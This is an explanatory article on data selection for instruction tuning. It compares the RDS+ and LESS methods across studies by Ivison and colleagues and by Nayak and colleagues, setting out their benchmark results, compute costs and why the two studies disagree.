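*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, which Ivison and Dasigi wrote in 2025 with Muru Zhang, Faeze Brahman and Pang Wei Koh, cites DEFT among the earlier methods that compare examples by a model's internal representations. It tests an improved version of this approach, RDS+, on pools of millions of examples.

DEFT's equal weighting of tokens makes sense for T5's encoder, which reads a text in both directions, so each token's list of numbers can reflect the whole text. Llama models read from left to right, and the list for the first token contains nothing about what follows. RDS+ therefore gives later tokens more weight. For a text of L tokens with final-layer outputs h_1 to h_L, the weight of token i is

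w_i = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

and the representation is

w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_L h_L

In a text of 100 tokens, the second half gets about 75% of the weight. This weighting helps a little. When Ivison's team selected 10,000 examples for each task from a pool of 200,000, models trained on those examples averaged 46.4 with this weighting and 45.8 with equal weights.

A much larger difference from DEFT is that RDS+ uses labeled query examples. Some tasks need only a few (8 for GSM8K, a grade-school math test) and others need more (500 for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages), but each example must come with its answer. In the same experiment, leaving the answers out of the representations lowered the average score from 46.4 to 43.2, only one point above balanced random selection at 42.2. That lead is almost the same as DEFT's 0.9-point lead on P3. Surprisingly, using only the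 answers worked better than using only the questions, averaging 45.1, even though some answers are just the letter of a multiple-choice option.

RDS+ also fills the training set differently. It cycles through the query examples, adding the next most similar pool example for each, until the set reaches the desired size, rather than taking a fixed number of neighbors per query. For a general model, it first scores each pool example for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's queries. It then cycles through the tasks in the same way, adding the next highest-scoring example for each.

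Turn-taking prevents one task from crowding out the others. Ivison's team also tried averaging each example's scores across tasks and keeping the examples with the highest averages, but the trained model's score dropped from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarity scores are higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's. Averaging therefore favors examples that resemble math problems.

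### Ten thousand examples out of 5.8 million

To build a realistic pool, Ivison's team kept nearly all the data in Tülu 2's source datasets, which gave 5.8 million examples, about 70% of them from one source. They chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each set. Selecting the examples with RDS+ gave an average score of 50.5, compared with 41.1 for balanced random selection.

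This lead of 9.4 points is ten times DEFT's lead over balanced random selection. It is also more than twice the 4.2 points that RDS+ gained with the pool of 200,000, so RDS+ benefits from a larger pool. Four of the seven methods that Ivison's team compared across the two pools did worse with the larger one, including methods that rank examples by how poorly the model predicts them.

Two tests account for almost two thirds of the lead. RDS+ scored 53.5 against 29.0 on AlpacaEval and 33.9 against 16.5 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result needs care because the pool includes the collection of step-by-step solutions that Tülu 2 drew on. According to Ivison and colleagues' Tülu 2 paper, that collection contains GSM8K's own training questions, so a search with GSM8K queries probably finds many of them. Using them is legitimate, but retrieving a task's own training data is easier than finding useful examples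 from other tasks.

### Against the hand-made mixes

The next experiments used one training set for all seven tests, matched in size to the official Tülu mixes (326,000 examples for Tülu 2 and 939,000 for Tülu 3). For the Tülu 3 comparison, Ivison's team used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a pool of 4.8 million examples built from Tülu 3's sources.

| Training data | Average, Tülu 2 pool | Average, Tülu 3 pool |
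|---|---|---|
| RDS+, queries from the benchmarks | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, queries from Arena Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |
| Official Tülu mix | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| Balanced random | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Plain random | 44.5 | 74.6 |

RDS+ beat the hand-made Tülu 2 mix on five of the seven tests, but its 1.4-point lead in the average depends on GSM8K, where RDS+ scored 35.2 against 22.7. On the other six tests, the Tülu 2 mix averaged 53.9 against 53.5 for RDS+, mainly because it scored almost nine points higher on AlpacaEval.

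On the Tülu 3 pool, both kinds of random selection also beat the official mix. A random draw from the same pool closes about half of the gap between RDS+ and the official mix, so that half is not evidence that the search helps. RDS+ still leads random selection by about 1.5 points, but its score comes from a single run, whereas the random scores are averages of three runs.

The official mix took months of work and still did worse than a random sample on these seven tests, but it had to serve purposes that the tests don't cover. About 12% of it is safety data, such as examples of how to respond to harmful requests and to attempts to get around a model's restrictions. None of the seven tests measures safety, and Ivison's team acknowledge that they did not analyze it. Turn-taking selection looks only for examples that resemble its queries, so without queries about safety it doesn't ensure that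 the training set contains enough of this data, and a model could improve on all seven tests while becoming easier to misuse.

RDS+ also has an advantage on the tests because its queries come from the same benchmarks as the test questions. Tülu's developers had also adjusted their mixes after looking at benchmark scores, which partly offsets this advantage. Still, a developer who wants a general model can't supply queries for every future use.

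Ivison's team therefore tried queries from outside the benchmarks. With Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests from chatbot users, RDS+ averaged 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, half a point less than with benchmark queries. With WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, it averaged 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. Based on the Arena Hard result, the team suggested that a good set of queries produces a mix that generalizes to unseen tasks.

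Results on the Tülu 3 pool do not support this. Selecting data with the Arena Hard queries gave a score of 67.3, more than seven points below random selection. The AlpacaEval score was excellent, at 84.5, but the multilingual score was 49.4, against 72.1 with benchmark queries, and SQuAD fell from 90.2 to 66.3. The selected data suited chatbot users' requests, and the model did badly at tasks that look different. For a general model, choosing the queries is a way of choosing the mix, and it can leave out skills just as a hand-made mix can.

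### What the search costs

Before RDS+ can select anything, a model has to process the whole pool. Ivison's team estimate the cost by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with N parameters, they count 2N operations to process a token and 6N to train on it, and they treat every example as 2,048 tokens long. For a pool of P examples, of which the user selects D and trains on them for two epochs, the estimates are

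selection: 2 × 2,048 × 2N × P

training: 2 × 2,048 × 6N × D

Selection therefore costs P/(3D) times as much as training. With a pool of 5.8 million, that is about 193 times for 10,000 selected examples and 6 times for 326,000. (The selection formula charges for two passes over the pool, though one should be enough. The reported timings are nevertheless close to it: processing the Tülu 3 pool took 87 hours of GPU time, and training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour.)

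Searching this pool takes as much computation as training on 1.9 million examples, however few the user then selects. A developer who skips the search can use that computation to train on more random data. When Ivison's team compared the two approaches at equal total computation, RDS+ began to outperform random selection at around 326,000 selected examples. At that size, selection and training together took about 40% as much computation as training on the entire pool, and the model scored within 0.1 points of one trained on everything. With more than a million selected examples, RDS+ did better than training on the full pool.

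Developers can reduce the compute needed for selection by reusing the pool's representations for new tasks, as with DEFT's index, and by searching with a smaller model. In an experiment with a pool of 100,000, selection with a 1.5-billion-parameter model led to an average of 61.9 across eight trained models, compared with 63.0 for the best selector, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version.

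### An independent test

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues at Harvard and MIT reached a less favorable view of RDS+ in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They varied the representation of the examples and the rule for selecting among them one at a time, whereas earlier papers had changed both together.

The main rival to RDS+ in their study is LESS, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. LESS compares the effects that examples would have on a model during training. In the version that Nayak and colleagues used, it works as follows:

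1. Train the model briefly on 10,000 random pool examples, using a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and save it at four points along the way.
2. At each saved point, compute the gradient for every query example. This is a list of numbers describing how the error on that example changes as each parameter changes.
3. For every pool example, compute the update that the training algorithm would make after seeing it.
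4. Compress each list to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between lists.
5. Compare the compressed lists.

The similarity of query q and pool example z is

Σ_t η_t cos( g_t(q), u_t(z) )

where g_t(q) is the query's compressed gradient at saved point t, u_t(z) is the pool example's compressed update, and η_t is the average learning rate around that point. The cosine is high when the two lists point in similar directions. A high total suggests that training on z would also reduce the error on q, even if the two texts have little in common.

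To test whether closeness predicts usefulness, Nayak and colleagues sorted a pool of about 198,000 examples into ten groups by distance from the queries. They trained Llama 2 on 500 examples from each group and measured its loss (prediction error) on the query examples. With LESS, the loss rose steadily with distance on all five target tasks. With RDS+, the relationship was weak, and on the hard reasoning tasks the farthest group sometimes gave the lowest loss. This is a serious problem for nearest-neighbor methods, which rely on the nearest examples being the most useful.

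But lower loss on the queries did not reliably lead to better test scores, which are what users care about. On four of the five tasks, the nearest group according to GTR, an off-the-shelf text-embedding model, gave better test scores than the nearest group according to LESS, despite much higher loss on the queries. LESS was the best predictor of query loss in the study, but it is less dependable for choosing a training set.

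Nayak and colleagues then selected between 500 and 10,000 examples. LESS was best on three tasks and RDS+ on GSM8K, while random selection was competitive with RDS+ on coding. Targeted selection helped most when the budget was small, and random samples often caught up as the budget grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3 4B on a test of professional knowledge, the model did better without finetuning. Many earlier papers had not included the model without finetuning in their comparisons.

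The ranking changed again with Dolci Instruct, a newer Ai2 collection from the Olmo 3 project that builds on the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 mixes. When the pool was 200,000 Dolci Instruct examples, RDS+ often matched or beat LESS on reasoning, coding and math, but LESS still did better on multilingual questions. LESS also still predicted query loss well, but no method was consistently best across tasks, models and budgets.

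### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Nayak and colleagues took their first pool from the 200,000-example experiment in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, where RDS+ averaged 46.4 and LESS 44.2. Almost four fifths of that gap came from one coding test with 148 problems. On the other three tests that both studies used, LESS was already ahead by an average of 1.6 points. Nayak and colleagues also left out AlpacaEval, one of the two tests that accounted for most of RDS+'s lead over random selection in the large pool.

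Pool size matters too. Selecting 10,000 examples from 198,000 means taking the nearest 5%, many of which may not be very near, while selecting 10,000 from 5.8 million means taking only the nearest 0.2%. Nayak and colleagues never tested RDS+ under the conditions where it had its largest lead, and Ivison's team never ran LESS on the large pool because it would have taken too much compute.

The share of the pool selected may be a more useful comparison than the number of examples, on which the two studies seem to disagree most. Random selection caught up by 10,000 examples in one study, while RDS+ stayed ahead into the millions in the other. In the 5.8-million pool, 326,000 examples are also between 5 and 6%, and at that point RDS+ led balanced random selection by 3.4 points, down from 9.4 at 0.2%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one is for a single general model and the other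 for separate models, but both studies are consistent with an advantage that shrinks as the selected share grows.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the closest possible training set can gain over a random one. This limit does little to explain how quickly random selection catches up. For a budget of B examples and representations with d entries, its leading budget-dependent term shrinks as B^(−1/d). With d = 8,192, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces that term by less than 0.1%. They point out that the effective number of dimensions may be much lower, but the proof also assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped training problem, which language models don't have.

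Finally, the studies account for compute differently. Nayak and colleagues compare training sets of equal size, which leaves out the compute used for selection. Including it would have further weakened the case for selection at the sizes they tested, since 10,000 examples is far below the size at which Ivison's team found that the benefit of RDS+ outweighed the compute it required. LESS needs more compute because it calculates gradients for the whole pool at several checkpoints. By the 2025 paper's formula, which assumes three checkpoints, selecting with LESS takes 1.5 times as much compute as training on the entire pool. Nayak and colleagues found a possible way to reduce this. They computed the gradients with models of only 135 million parameters, and the examples these models selected for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 matched or beat random selection on all five tasks.
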